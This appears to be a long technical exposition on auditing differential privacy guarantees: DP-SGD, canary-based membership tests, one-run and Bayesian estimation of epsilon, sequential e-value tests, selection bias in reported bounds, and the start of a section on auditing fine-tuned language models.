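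One of their example policies allows each user a total ε of 10 across all releases, but only 3 across those that use a highly sensitive attribute. Another feature lets an organization use a larger privacy budget for models that outsiders can only query. A strict limit applies to ordinary releases, and a looser one applies to ordinary releases and these models combined, so the organization cannot use the models' larger budgets to release extra counts. The looser limit relies on known attacks being weaker against these models, a distinction that DP itself does not make. If the organization later publishes a model's parameters, that justification no longer holds, and the organization cannot recover the privacy budget it has already used.

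## Training by noisy gradient steps, audited step by step

The previous sections treated a model trained with DP-SGD as a single release, but training consists of hundreds or thousands of noisy computations on the same records. Someone who sees every step is like the adversary who keeps asking the hospital for its count. Participants in federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model together, may have this access. The standard privacy proofs for DP-SGD also assume an adversary who sees every step, even if the company publishes only the final model.

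### How DP-SGD works

A neural network's output depends on its weights, which may number in the millions. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per weight that indicates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on some of the records. It then adjusts the weights slightly. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on this process and adds noise to hide it. Each step of training works as follows:

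1. The program draws a random batch, which includes each record independently with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C (clipping).
4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. It multiplies the noisy sum by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

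One record can change the sum by at most C, so C is the sensitivity, and the noise multiplier σ sets the noise relative to C. Each step is a Gaussian mechanism applied to a random batch. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding up the ε of each step would give a total far above 10,000 for an accurate network. With better accounting, the same algorithm can be proven to have a total below 10.

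Clipping without noise gives almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers with a particular image and 1,000 without it, clipping the gradients but adding no noise. Their audit gave lower bounds on ε between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping norm C. The highest bound the experiment could have given was 44.

### The repeated count inside training

To audit a step, the auditor plants a canary and measures the noisy sum only in the direction of the canary's gradient. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and g̃ₜ is the noisy sum at step t, the observation is the projection

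xₜ = ⟨u, g̃ₜ⟩ / C.

Suppose that every step uses all the records (q = 1), that the canary's gradient always has length C, and that the other records contribute nothing in this direction. Then xₜ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is 1 if the canary is in the data and 0 if it is not. This is the hospital adversary's choice between c + 1 and c, with Gaussian noise instead of Laplace. After T steps the log-likelihood ratio is

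(x₁ + … + x_T − T/2) / σ²,

so the observer needs only the sum of the projections. That sum averages T with the canary and 0 without it, and its standard deviation is σ√T in both cases. The two hypotheses therefore lie √T/σ standard deviations apart. The table gives the results for σ = 10, using the first section's conversion from ρ to ε.

| Steps | Gap in standard deviations | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Posterior from 50%, at the mean evidence | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
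|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9% | 62% | 5.8 |
| 400 | 2 | 37% | 88% | 12.5 |
| 900 | 3 | 75% | 98.9% | 20.3 |

Auditors can come close to these conditions with a Dirac canary, an artificial gradient that is zero except for one entry of size C. In a network with millions of weights, real gradients usually contribute very little to any single entry. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, checked this by comparing the scores of absent canaries in real training runs with the scores that noise alone would produce. The two distributions agreed except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores to compare.

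### Why random batches weaken the evidence

When q is below 1, the canary contributes to only some of the steps, and the observer does not know which. With the canary in the data, xₜ has a mean of 1 with probability q and a mean of 0 otherwise. The likelihood ratio for one step is therefore

1 − q + q·exp((xₜ − ½)/σ²).

A high projection is now weaker evidence, because the canary was probably not in that batch and noise could have produced the same value. In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, q was 8.19% and σ was about 2.62. With these settings, a projection of 1 multiplies the odds by about 1.006, compared with 1.075 if the canary were certain to be in the batch.

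The canary enters about 205 batches over the 2,500-step training run. An observer who knew which batches contained it could add up only the projections from those batches. The two hypotheses would then lie 5.5 standard deviations apart, and the observer would detect the canary 99.9% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. An observer who doesn't know which batches contained the canary has to add up all 2,500 projections, most of which contain only noise. This reduces the gap to q√T/σ, or 1.56 standard deviations, and the detection rate to about 22% at the same false positive rate. Adding up the exact log-likelihood ratios instead would do only slightly better.

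This protection depends on keeping the batches secret, and it is why small batches are attractive for privacy. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a bound of approximately Tq²/σ² on the Rényi divergence of order 2 for the whole run. Halving q while keeping σ and T the same cuts the bound to a quarter.

### Auditors who see every step

Early audits of DP-SGD trained a model thousands of times, with and without a canary. In 2021, Nasr and others obtained lower bounds close to the proven ε this way, but only in an artificial case where the training data was either empty or contained only the canary. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their lower bound was below 1 when the proven ε was 8.

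Part of the problem was how auditors converted error rates into ε. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 23%, even the best possible attack detects about 31% of the canaries, and the usual formula converts these rates into an ε of 0.3. The formula reaches the true ε only at extremely low error rates, which an auditor needs a huge number of trials to measure.

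If the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, the same two error rates determine how many standard deviations apart the hypotheses lie:

gap = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the example, the gap is about 0.25, which corresponds to the correct ε of 1. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the usual formula needed 100 million observations to come close to the true ε, while the Gaussian one needed 1,000.

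They also treated every step as a separate trial, so two training runs could supply thousands of observations. Composition converts the result for one step into a bound for the whole run. On CIFAR-10, using Dirac canaries and Bayesian credible intervals, they obtained lower bounds on ε of 0.95, 3.73, 7.09 and 13.95 for proven values of 1, 4, 8 and 16. Training on images made of random pixels gave similar results, so a tight audit does not require specially chosen training data. When the auditor could insert only an image and not an arbitrary gradient, the bounds remained tight for proven values below 10 on one type of network but were looser on another.

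This method is good at finding mistakes in code. In one test, a program with a stated ε of 1.27 added too little noise. The Gaussian audit detected the error when the true ε was 1.57, while older methods missed it even at 2.17. In another test, a program clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, and the audit gave a lower bound on ε above 35. But most of these experiments placed the canary in every batch, so they did not test the random sampling. Nasr and colleagues warn that the method would probably miss a mistake in how the program draws its batches.

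### Does hiding the steps help?

Companies that release a model usually publish only its final weights. In the full-batch case, this may hide nothing from an adversary who knows the starting weights. Each step subtracts the noisy gradient sum multiplied by the learning rate, so the total change in a weight is proportional to the sum of that weight's entries in the noisy gradient sums over all steps. For a Dirac canary, that sum is the sum of projections that contains all the evidence.

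Cebere, Bellet and Papernot confirmed this experimentally in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024). They chose one weight at random, added a gradient of length C to it at each of 250 steps, and looked only at how much the weight had changed by the end. On CIFAR-10, their lower bounds matched the proven ε. The usual attack, which plants a mislabelled image and measures the final model's loss on it, gave much lower bounds. In a network with only 68 weights, real gradients interfered with a randomly chosen weight, so Cebere and colleagues simulated the training in advance to find the weight that changed least. Using that weight made the audit nearly tight again.

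Hiding the steps can matter more when the canary enters only some batches. Cebere and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows which ones. If the adversary also sees every step, it can ignore the noise from steps without the canary, but the final weights include that noise. If one step in 25 includes the canary (250 of 6,250), the extra noise makes the gap in the final weights five times smaller. The measured lower bounds also fell as the canary appeared less often.

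The proven ε does not fall in the same way, because the canary can also influence later steps. A small change in the weights might lead the other records' gradients to push further in the same direction. To test how large this effect could be, Cebere and colleagues constructed an artificial training process with a single weight. The canary moves the weight once, at the first step. After that, the other gradients push the weight up as hard as clipping allows if it is above C/2, and down if it is below. When the batch was large relative to the noise, the final weight revealed as much as the first step had. When the batch was small, the lower bound settled at a smaller value but did not fall to zero.

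Annamalai, in *It's Our Loss* (2024), independently constructed a case in which the final weights leak as much as all the steps together. Cebere and colleagues point out that this construction also assumes a large batch relative to the noise. These results contrast with earlier proofs for convex problems, where the loss has no separate minima for training to settle in. There, the privacy loss of a record used only at the first step shrinks towards zero as training continues.

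Some proofs for non-convex problems show a benefit from hiding the steps. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, prove that the privacy loss stops growing if the program forces the weights back into a bounded region after every step. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) also studies bounded regions. Convergence is plausible in this setting because the bound limits how much the weights can differ, and noise from the last step can partly hide a limited difference. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large neural networks, whose weights are usually not bounded this way.

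These positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about training. No one yet knows how much protection hidden steps give in an ordinary network. Cebere and colleagues doubt that one real record could produce the ideal gradient at each step and also steer all the others, as in their artificial example. Until someone proves a better bound for such networks, a company that publishes only the final weights has no general justification for claiming a smaller ε.

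### Auditors who see only the outputs

An outside auditor may have access only to the final model's predictions. Nasr and colleagues tested this case with 2,000 models trained at ε = 8, half of them with a canary image. They measured how confidently each model gave the canary's assigned label. The best lower bound on ε was about 1.6, for a Wide ResNet (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10. Bounds were much lower for other datasets and networks, and the random images gave no useful bound.

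Limited access does not guarantee this much protection. Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro obtained nearly tight bounds from the final model by choosing the worst possible starting weights. The low bounds in ordinary runs may therefore result from the particular model and canary as well as the limited access.

An auditor who sees the noisy gradients can calculate the probability of each observation, because the noise distribution is public. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs usually has to estimate what the model would do without a record by training similar models on other data from the same population. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, show that this may take far more data than current attacks use. In their setting, an attacker sees a noisy average of n records, each with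 many attributes, but does not know how the attributes vary together. If the noise is ρ times as large as the spread of the data, matching a fully informed attacker can require on the order of n + n²ρ² other records. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million, ignoring constant factors.

Existing attacks use a number of records roughly proportional to n, mostly to set the threshold for a fixed test. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that audits based on these attacks may underestimate leakage. Their theorem concerns averages, so it does not show how large any underestimate is for neural networks.

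A developer can also lower an audit result without improving the proven guarantee. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DP-SGD that scores records during training and removes the most unusual ones. The audited ε fell to nearly zero in a range of standard tests, with little loss of accuracy, while the proven ε stayed the same. Canaries designed to evade the filter also gave a lower audited ε than they did without it.

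This low result may reflect real privacy or weak tests. Standard canaries are mislabelled or otherwise unusual, so a filter can remove the records the auditor is looking for. But Modi and colleagues checked whether filtering exposed other records instead, and found none that leaked as much as a standard canary in unfiltered training.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training even two copies of a large model can be too expensive, so Steinke and colleagues test many canaries in one run. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and gives each canary a score. If the auditor can see every step, the score is the sum of the projections. If the auditor can see only the final model, the score is how much the loss on the canary fell during training. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no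 guess about the rest.

Each coin flip gives a prior probability of 50%. Under pure DP, the posterior can be at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), even if the auditor learns the results of the previous flips. The chance of getting at least k of r guesses right is therefore no greater than the chance of getting at least k heads in r flips of a coin that lands heads with that probability. The auditor's lower bound on ε is the largest value that would make the observed number of correct guesses, or more, too unlikely. For example, 750 correct guesses out of 1,000 give a lower bound of about 0.98 with 95% confidence, and 75 out of 100 give about 0.70. Approximate DP adds a correction that depends on δ and the number of canaries.

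Steinke and colleagues added 5,000 Dirac canaries to a CIFAR-10 training run and observed every step. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit's lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the true confidence lower than the stated 95%.

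### Why guesses give loose bounds

The binomial limit is exact for randomized response, in which every answer can be equally strong evidence. Gaussian noise produces a few very revealing scores and many ambiguous ones. In the earlier example with a gap of 1.56 standard deviations, an auditor who makes a guess for every canary is right 78% of the time. Even with unlimited canaries, that success rate supports a lower bound on ε of only 1.28, although two normal distributions with this gap have an ε of about 7.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

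Guessing only about the most extreme scores improves accuracy but leaves fewer trials. A hundred guesses, all correct, support a bound of only 3.5, and a bound of 8 would take about 8,900 correct guesses with no mistakes. The canaries also share one model, so their effects can interfere with one another. To reduce this, Steinke and colleagues assigned each Dirac canary to a different weight. The experiments in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) used the same approach with 10,000 canaries. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett study the theoretical limits of such audits in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025).

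Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues improved the method in 2024 by pairing the canaries. The auditor includes one canary from each pair, guesses which one was included, and compares the results with the mechanism's full trade-off between false positives and false negatives. The bounds for Gaussian noise were still not tight. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) obtained tighter bounds, but only for independent guesses.

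In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), Xiang, Wang and colleagues removed that restriction. An auditor who keeps only the most confident guesses has selected the extremes of a larger set of scores, so their method calculates how accurate those guesses should be for a mechanism with a given trade-off curve, rather than treating them like ordinary guesses. They report tight bounds for Gaussian noise, even when the mechanism uses random batches.

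### Using the scores themselves

Agrawal and colleagues use scores instead of guesses. For each canary, they add up the projections over the whole run and divide by √T to get its score. With C = 1, the scores of absent canaries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Those of included canaries are approximately normal, with mean √T·q and variance σ² + q(1 − q). The auditor estimates both means and variances from the scores, finds all the values consistent with the data at 95% confidence, and reports the smallest ε that any of them implies.

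At a proven ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, this method gave a lower bound of 6.65, compared with 4.70 for the method by Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.33 for the original one-run audit. Across all tested values of ε, its lower bound was between 63% and 84% of the proven value. With 100 canaries, it gave tighter bounds than the other methods did with nearly 2,500.

The difference is large enough to affect whether an audit catches a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors into a program that claimed ε = 8. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

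| Training program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |

The tighter bounds depend on the scores being normally distributed. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε depends on events too rare to appear reliably among 5,000 scores, so the auditor must infer their probability from the fitted curves. This is reasonable for correctly implemented DP-SGD, where Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the normal approximation changes the relevant probabilities by only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at their settings. The three errors in the table also leave the scores approximately normal. But a fault that completely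 exposed a record in rare cases would not, and the fitted curves could then be misleading. The guess-based audit by Steinke and colleagues gives looser bounds but does not require normally distributed scores.

### One run and only the final model

Agrawal and colleagues' results require access to every noisy gradient. One-run audits with access to only the final model still give weak bounds. Better canaries can improve these bounds, as can a stronger membership attack, such as the one in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025).

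In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjust the pixels of the canary images to make their membership easier to detect. To do this, they calculate how changing each pixel would affect the outcome of a complete training run. Optimizing the images on a small network without privacy protection takes relatively little compute, and the same images also work on larger networks trained with DP-SGD. In some settings, the optimized images more than doubled the lower bound that standard canaries gave.

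Even so, the bounds remain far below the proven values. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tested another way of designing canaries on CIFAR-10 models. At a proven ε of 10, the average lower bounds were between about 0.7 and 1.0, with standard deviations of about 0.4 between runs. At ε = 1, every method tested, including Boglioni and colleagues' canaries, gave a bound close to zero.

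## Estimating epsilon itself from repeated tests

Bayes' rule has two uses in this field that are easy to confuse. An adversary who knows how a mechanism works uses it to calculate the probability that a person's record is in the data. An auditor, who planted the record and so knows whether it is in the data, can use it to estimate how much the mechanism leaks, in the form of a probability distribution for ε.

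An observer can be certain about the private data without being certain about ε, and vice versa. The hospital adversary becomes nearly sure of a patient's diagnosis after fifty answers, even if the server adds exactly the noise it should. Conversely, an auditor who runs a mechanism with ε = 0.1 many thousands of times can estimate ε closely, but even the best guess about the input to any single run is right at most 52.5% of the time.

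### A posterior for epsilon

The usual conversion to ε sets confidence limits on the attack's two error rates separately. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, treat the two rates together:

1. The auditor runs the attack on many separately trained models and counts its false positives and false negatives.
2. Each error rate starts with a Jeffreys prior, the Beta(½, ½) distribution. After k errors in N trials, its posterior is Beta(k + ½, N − k + ½).
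3. The runs with the record are independent of the runs without it, so the joint posterior is the product of the two.
4. For each value of ε, the auditor adds up the posterior probability of every pair of error rates that (ε, δ)-DP allows. This total is the probability that the true ε of the attack is no larger than that value.

A 90% credible interval runs from the ε at which the cumulative posterior probability reaches 5% to the ε at which it reaches 95%. Only the lower end gives a bound on the mechanism's own ε, a lower bound, because a stronger attack could reveal more than this one did.

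Their worked example has 200 trials:

| | Attack answers "in" | Attack answers "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the data | 65 | 35 |
| Record not in the data | 25 | 75 |

The observed rates correspond to an ε of about 0.96. Two separate intervals for the error rates give a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, while the joint posterior gives 0.522 to 1.268. The first range is wider because each end assumes that both error rates are at their extremes in the same direction. Two independent estimates are rarely that far off together, so the range contains 99.8% of the posterior probability when it needs only 90%. (Applying the definitions directly to the table gives about 0.48 to 1.45 and 0.66 to 1.28. Both ranges are narrower than the published ones, but the relative gain is almost the same.)

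For an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating ε to within 0.15 took about 1,500 trials with standard confidence intervals and just over 500 with the joint posterior. In experiments with 1,000 trials on image and text classifiers, the Bayesian intervals were 34% to 40% narrower than the standard ones. For a text classifier trained without DP, the interval for ε was 0.60–3.3 with the standard method and 1.08–2.7 with the Bayesian one.

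Each trial still requires a new model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained 6,666 models, using about 10,000 GPU-hours, partly to test whether one model could supply many trials. For models trained with DP, taking 10 or 100 trials from each model barely changed the results. Taking all 1,000 from one model caused a large error for the image records that were easiest to detect, and it lowered the bottom of the interval from 1.08 to 0.62 for the text classifier trained without DP. Unlike the one-run audits in the previous section, this shortcut has not been proven valid.

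### How much the prior matters

The prior hardly matters when an attack makes a reasonable number of errors of both kinds. For the 200 trials, replacing the Jeffreys prior with a uniform one moves the ends of the interval by less than 0.02. The prior matters more when an attack makes very few errors. For a perfect attack over 2,000 trials, limits based on the Jeffreys prior raise the lower bound on ε to 6.25, from 5.8 in the first section.

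In one image experiment, the attack labeled all 1,000 trials "in", which gives no information about membership. The standard methods gave an interval for epsilon from zero to infinity, but the Bayesian method gave 0.098 to 5.9. Those bounds come almost entirely from the prior, and a uniform prior would have put the upper bound at about 3.7. The finite interval hides the lack of evidence here, although Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues present such intervals as an advantage.

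The lower end of the interval can also mislead. Another attack flagged 35.9% of the records that were in the data and 36.6% of those that were not, slightly worse than chance, yet its interval for ε was 0.0054 to 0.17. An ε of zero would require the two rates to match almost exactly, which has almost no probability under the posterior. The lower end is therefore nearly always above zero, so a Bayesian interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a leak.

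### Allowing for a weak attack

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues estimate the ε that one attack demonstrates. To estimate the mechanism's ε, an auditor must also make an assumption about the attack's strength. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) treats that strength as a second unknown, s, between 0 and 1. Its model assumes that an attack's error rates are equally likely to be any pair that (ε, δ)-DP allows but (sε, sδ)-DP would rule out. If s is close to 1, every attack comes close to the limit that ε sets.

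The posterior for ε and s has no simple formula, so the method samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program moves at random through possible values of ε and s, accepting or rejecting each move so that the time it spends near any pair of values is proportional to that pair's posterior probability. The method can combine results from several attacks and pairs of datasets.

For an attack with error rates of 40%, the intervals were as narrow as those of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues only when s was at least 0.9. They were much wider for weaker attacks. Yıldırım and colleagues conclude that treating an ordinary attack as the strongest possible one makes auditors overconfident that a system is private.

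They also tested small networks that recognize handwritten digits, adding Gaussian noise to the weights after training. The networks started from random weights, and the audit used 20 pairs of datasets.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 90% interval for ε |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95–10.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.61–9.62 |
| 0.05 | 2.80–7.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.00–2.12 |

The estimates fall as the noise increases, as they should. But the network without noise has no proven finite ε, so its estimated upper limit of 10 must depend heavily on the priors.

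The method estimates the strength of the attacks from how widely their results vary, so it is more cautious than assuming s = 1. But if every attack had the same weakness, their error rates would cluster, and the method would give a low estimate of ε and a high estimate of attack strength. It therefore cannot account for a better kind of attack that nobody has tried.

### Using more than one threshold

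An attack that compares a score with a threshold uses only part of the information in the score. Koskela and Mohammadi (2024), in *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*, instead estimate the whole distribution of scores with and without the target record. They divide the possible scores into bins and count how many fall into each. If a share p_j of the scores from one dataset and q_j from the other fall into bin j, then for a given ε the mechanism needs a δ of at least

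Σ_j max(p_j − e^ε·q_j, 0),

apart from sampling error. Grouping scores into bins is post-processing, so it cannot exaggerate the difference between the true distributions. With two bins, the calculation is the same as the usual threshold attack.

More bins help when the noise is not simply Gaussian or when the auditor does not know its form. Nasr and colleagues found that no single threshold captures the full trade-off between false positives and false negatives for one noisy gradient step on a random batch. Koskela and Mohammadi recovered this trade-off curve accurately using 100,000 samples from each dataset, without knowing the sampling rate or the amount of noise. They did the same for the Laplace mechanism.

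These curves are estimates, not lower bounds with a stated confidence. To get a valid bound on δ from the accompanying theorems, an auditor must subtract a sampling error multiplied by 1 + e^ε. With 100 bins and 100,000 samples, that correction is about 0.12 at ε = 1 and 0.67 at ε = 3, far larger than any δ that matters in practice. The histogram is therefore better for showing the shape of the leakage than for refuting a privacy claim with a large ε.

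### Checking after every sample

With all of these methods, the auditor must choose the number of trials in advance. Running too few may leave the result inconclusive, and running too many wastes computing time. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after each new trial does not solve this, because every check is another chance to reject a true claim by accident.

González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, describe a test that allows constant checking. In each round t, the auditor runs the mechanism once on each of two neighbouring datasets and gets outputs X_t and Y_t. Beforehand, the auditor uses the earlier outputs to choose a function f_t that tends to be larger on outputs from the first dataset. If the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, the average difference between f_t(X_t) and f_t(Y_t) can be at most

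τ = √2·(1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)).

This limit applies to every function in the class from which the auditor chooses. The auditor starts with K₀ = 1 and updates

K_t = K_{t−1}·(1 + λ_t·[f_t(X_t) − f_t(Y_t) − τ]).

K works like a gambler's capital, and λ_t is the size of the bet that the difference will exceed τ. The auditor sets λ_t before seeing the new outputs and keeps it small enough that K cannot become negative. If the privacy claim is true, each factor has a mean of at most 1. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with this property an e-value.

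The auditor rejects the claim as soon as the capital K reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of α = 5%. If the claim is true, the bets are never favourable, so the expected capital cannot rise above the initial 1, even if the auditor stops on reaching 20. If K had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the expected capital under this stopping rule would exceed 1, so the chance of rejecting a true claim is at most 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers all rounds at once, so the auditor can check K after every round.

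If the claim is false and the functions detect the violation, K grows exponentially. The expected number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the amount by which the largest average difference exceeds τ. The auditor does not need to know Δ.

### From 50,000 samples to a few hundred

González and colleagues tested programs that publish a noisy average. The correct versions use a noisy count of the records both to calculate the average and to set the amount of noise. One faulty design uses the true count for both, and the other uses the noisy count to set the noise but the true count to calculate the average. The table shows how often the test detected each fault in 20 attempts, and how many samples it needed on average when it succeeded.

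| Faulty program | Detected at ε = 0.01 | Samples | Detected at ε = 0.1 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, true count for both | 100% | 331 | 100% | 920 |
| Laplace, noisy count for the noise only | 100% | 192 | 95% | 770 |
| Gaussian, true count for both | 100% | 264 | 100% | 562 |
| Gaussian, noisy count for the noise only | 85% | 1,139 | 5% | 4,776 |

The test never rejected the correct versions. González and colleagues summarize the improvement as a drop from 50,000 samples to a few hundred. At ε = 0.01, an earlier test with a fixed sample size missed both faulty versions that use the noisy count only for the noise, even with 500,000 samples.

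The improvement comes partly from sequential testing and partly from using 20 initial samples to decide how fine a difference between outputs to look for. When González and colleagues added this initial step to the older test, its detection rate for the Gaussian program with the true count rose from 0% to 100%. For the other Gaussian program, the sequential method raised the detection rate from 50% or less to 100%.

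They also audited DP-SGD, using the projections described in the previous section. Each training step supplied a new pair of samples. For a faulty program, the test rejected a claim of ε = 0.01 per step after an average of 60 samples and ε = 0.1 after 75, well before one training run would have finished. Testing many values of ε in parallel gave a lower bound of 0.43 after 250 samples and 0.59 after 2,500. A variant of the test reached 0.79 after 250. These figures are for a single step with the canary always present, so they do not show whether the random batches or the accounting for the whole run are correct.

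The test is weak when ε is above about 0.6. The limit τ is 0.07 at ε = 0.1, 0.41 at ε = 0.6 and 1.28 at ε = 3, and no mechanism can produce an average difference above 1.41. When ε is large, a violation can therefore exceed τ only slightly, so K grows little. When the true ε was about 3, the lower bound rose very slowly.

### E-values and Bayes factors

The running product resembles a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. When a hypothesis covers several possibilities, the Bayes factor averages over them using a prior. If the claim specified one exact output distribution, a Bayes factor against it would be an e-value, and the same stopping rule would work. But a claim of ε-DP covers many mechanisms, and an e-value must have a mean of at most 1 under each of them.

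Suppose a device uses randomized response with a claimed ε of ln 3, which means it should tell the truth at most 75% of the time. An auditor who knows the true answer uses a uniform prior for the truth rate, from 50% to 75% if the claim is true and from 75% to 100% if it is false. If the first report is truthful, it multiplies the Bayes factor against the claim by 0.875/0.625 = 1.4. If it is false, it multiplies the factor by 0.125/0.375 = 0.33. For a device that tells the truth exactly 75% of the time, the mean multiplier is about 1.13, even though the claim is true. An auditor who keeps checking and stops when the Bayes factor reaches 20 will eventually reject this device.

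To obtain an e-value, the auditor can compare the alternative with a truth rate of exactly 75%. The factors become 0.875/0.75 = 1.17 and 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. They average 1 for this device and less than 1 for any device with a lower truth rate.

A Bayes factor is easier to interpret than an e-value, since multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. An e-value of 20 does not mean that the odds are 20 to 1 against the claim. A Bayes factor can also support a claim, whereas a small e-value may only mean that the auditor bet on the wrong difference.

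### When an audit rejects a claim

The 2025 survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* distinguishes between auditing to verify a guarantee and auditing to estimate the actual leakage. If a valid lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value, the proof, the code or the privacy accounting contains an error. *Debugging Differential Privacy* describes an audit of a training method that appeared to improve on the state of the art by a factor of 30. The audit rejected the method's privacy claim with 99.9999999% confidence.

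Weaker rejections can be false alarms. Many auditors try several thresholds and report the highest lower bound without adjusting the confidence level. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this practice in much of the literature, including the work of Nasr and colleagues and the one-run audit by Steinke and colleagues. When Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed earlier audits, the bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid bounds were 5% to 93% smaller than the published ones. The problem had gone unnoticed because most bounds were so far below the theoretical limit that inflating them did not push them above it.

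An auditor can avoid the bias by fixing the threshold in advance, or by choosing it on one part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. The auditor can also divide the permitted error rate among the thresholds, so that with 100 thresholds and an overall error rate of 5%, each one gets 0.05%. The sequential test avoids this bias because the auditor chooses each function using only earlier samples.

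A rejection does not show where the fault is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* presents a tool that examines the program's internal steps. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each of those steps return the recorded output. Code that should not depend on the private data must now behave identically, and any difference exposes a leak. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ by more than the sensitivity declared in the program. Neither check needs thousands of trials. The tool found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries.

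### When a system passes

A poor choice of datasets, like a weak attack, can let a faulty system pass an audit. The test by González and colleagues used a dataset with one record and a neighbour with two. In the faulty Laplace program that uses the true count, adding the second record halves the noise scale, which makes outputs near the centre about twice as likely, while ε = 0.01 permits a factor of only 1.01. With 1,000 and 1,001 records, the noise scale would change by 0.1%, and the same test would be very unlikely to detect the fault.

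Passing an audit does not show that the code is correct, either. *SnapAudit* (2025) tested a common mistake, using the variance of Gaussian noise in place of its standard deviation. The system under test had a language model answer questions using private examples in its prompt. At a claimed ε of 8, the correct standard deviation was 0.85, but the mistake reduced it to 0.72. The audit detected the violation, with lower bounds on ε of about 9.6 on two datasets. If the correct standard deviation is above 1, the same mistake adds too much noise. The answers become less accurate but the privacy guarantee still holds, so a privacy audit would not detect the mistake.

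## Language models fine-tuned with differential privacy and planted records

Companies often fine-tune a language model, which means taking one already trained on public text and training it further on their own emails, support chats or medical notes. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a phone number that appears in one of the emails. An outsider cannot tell whether the number came from that email, another email or the public text. For a noisy count, the adversary could use a formula to calculate the probability of each answer with and without the target's record. No such formula exists for a language model, so the adversary would have to estimate the two probabilities by fine-tuning the model many times.

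Canaries avoid this problem. As in the one-run audits of DP-SGD, the auditor writes many artificial records, adds a random half to the training data, and keeps the rest as a control group. Because the split is random, a consistent difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the two groups must come from training.

### Canaries that a model will memorize

A canary is useful only if training on it changes the model noticeably. Developers have often used strings of random tokens as canaries and concluded that their models memorize little, yet other researchers have extracted real training text from such models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that these findings conflict because extraction finds the text a model memorized best, which usually doesn't include random strings.

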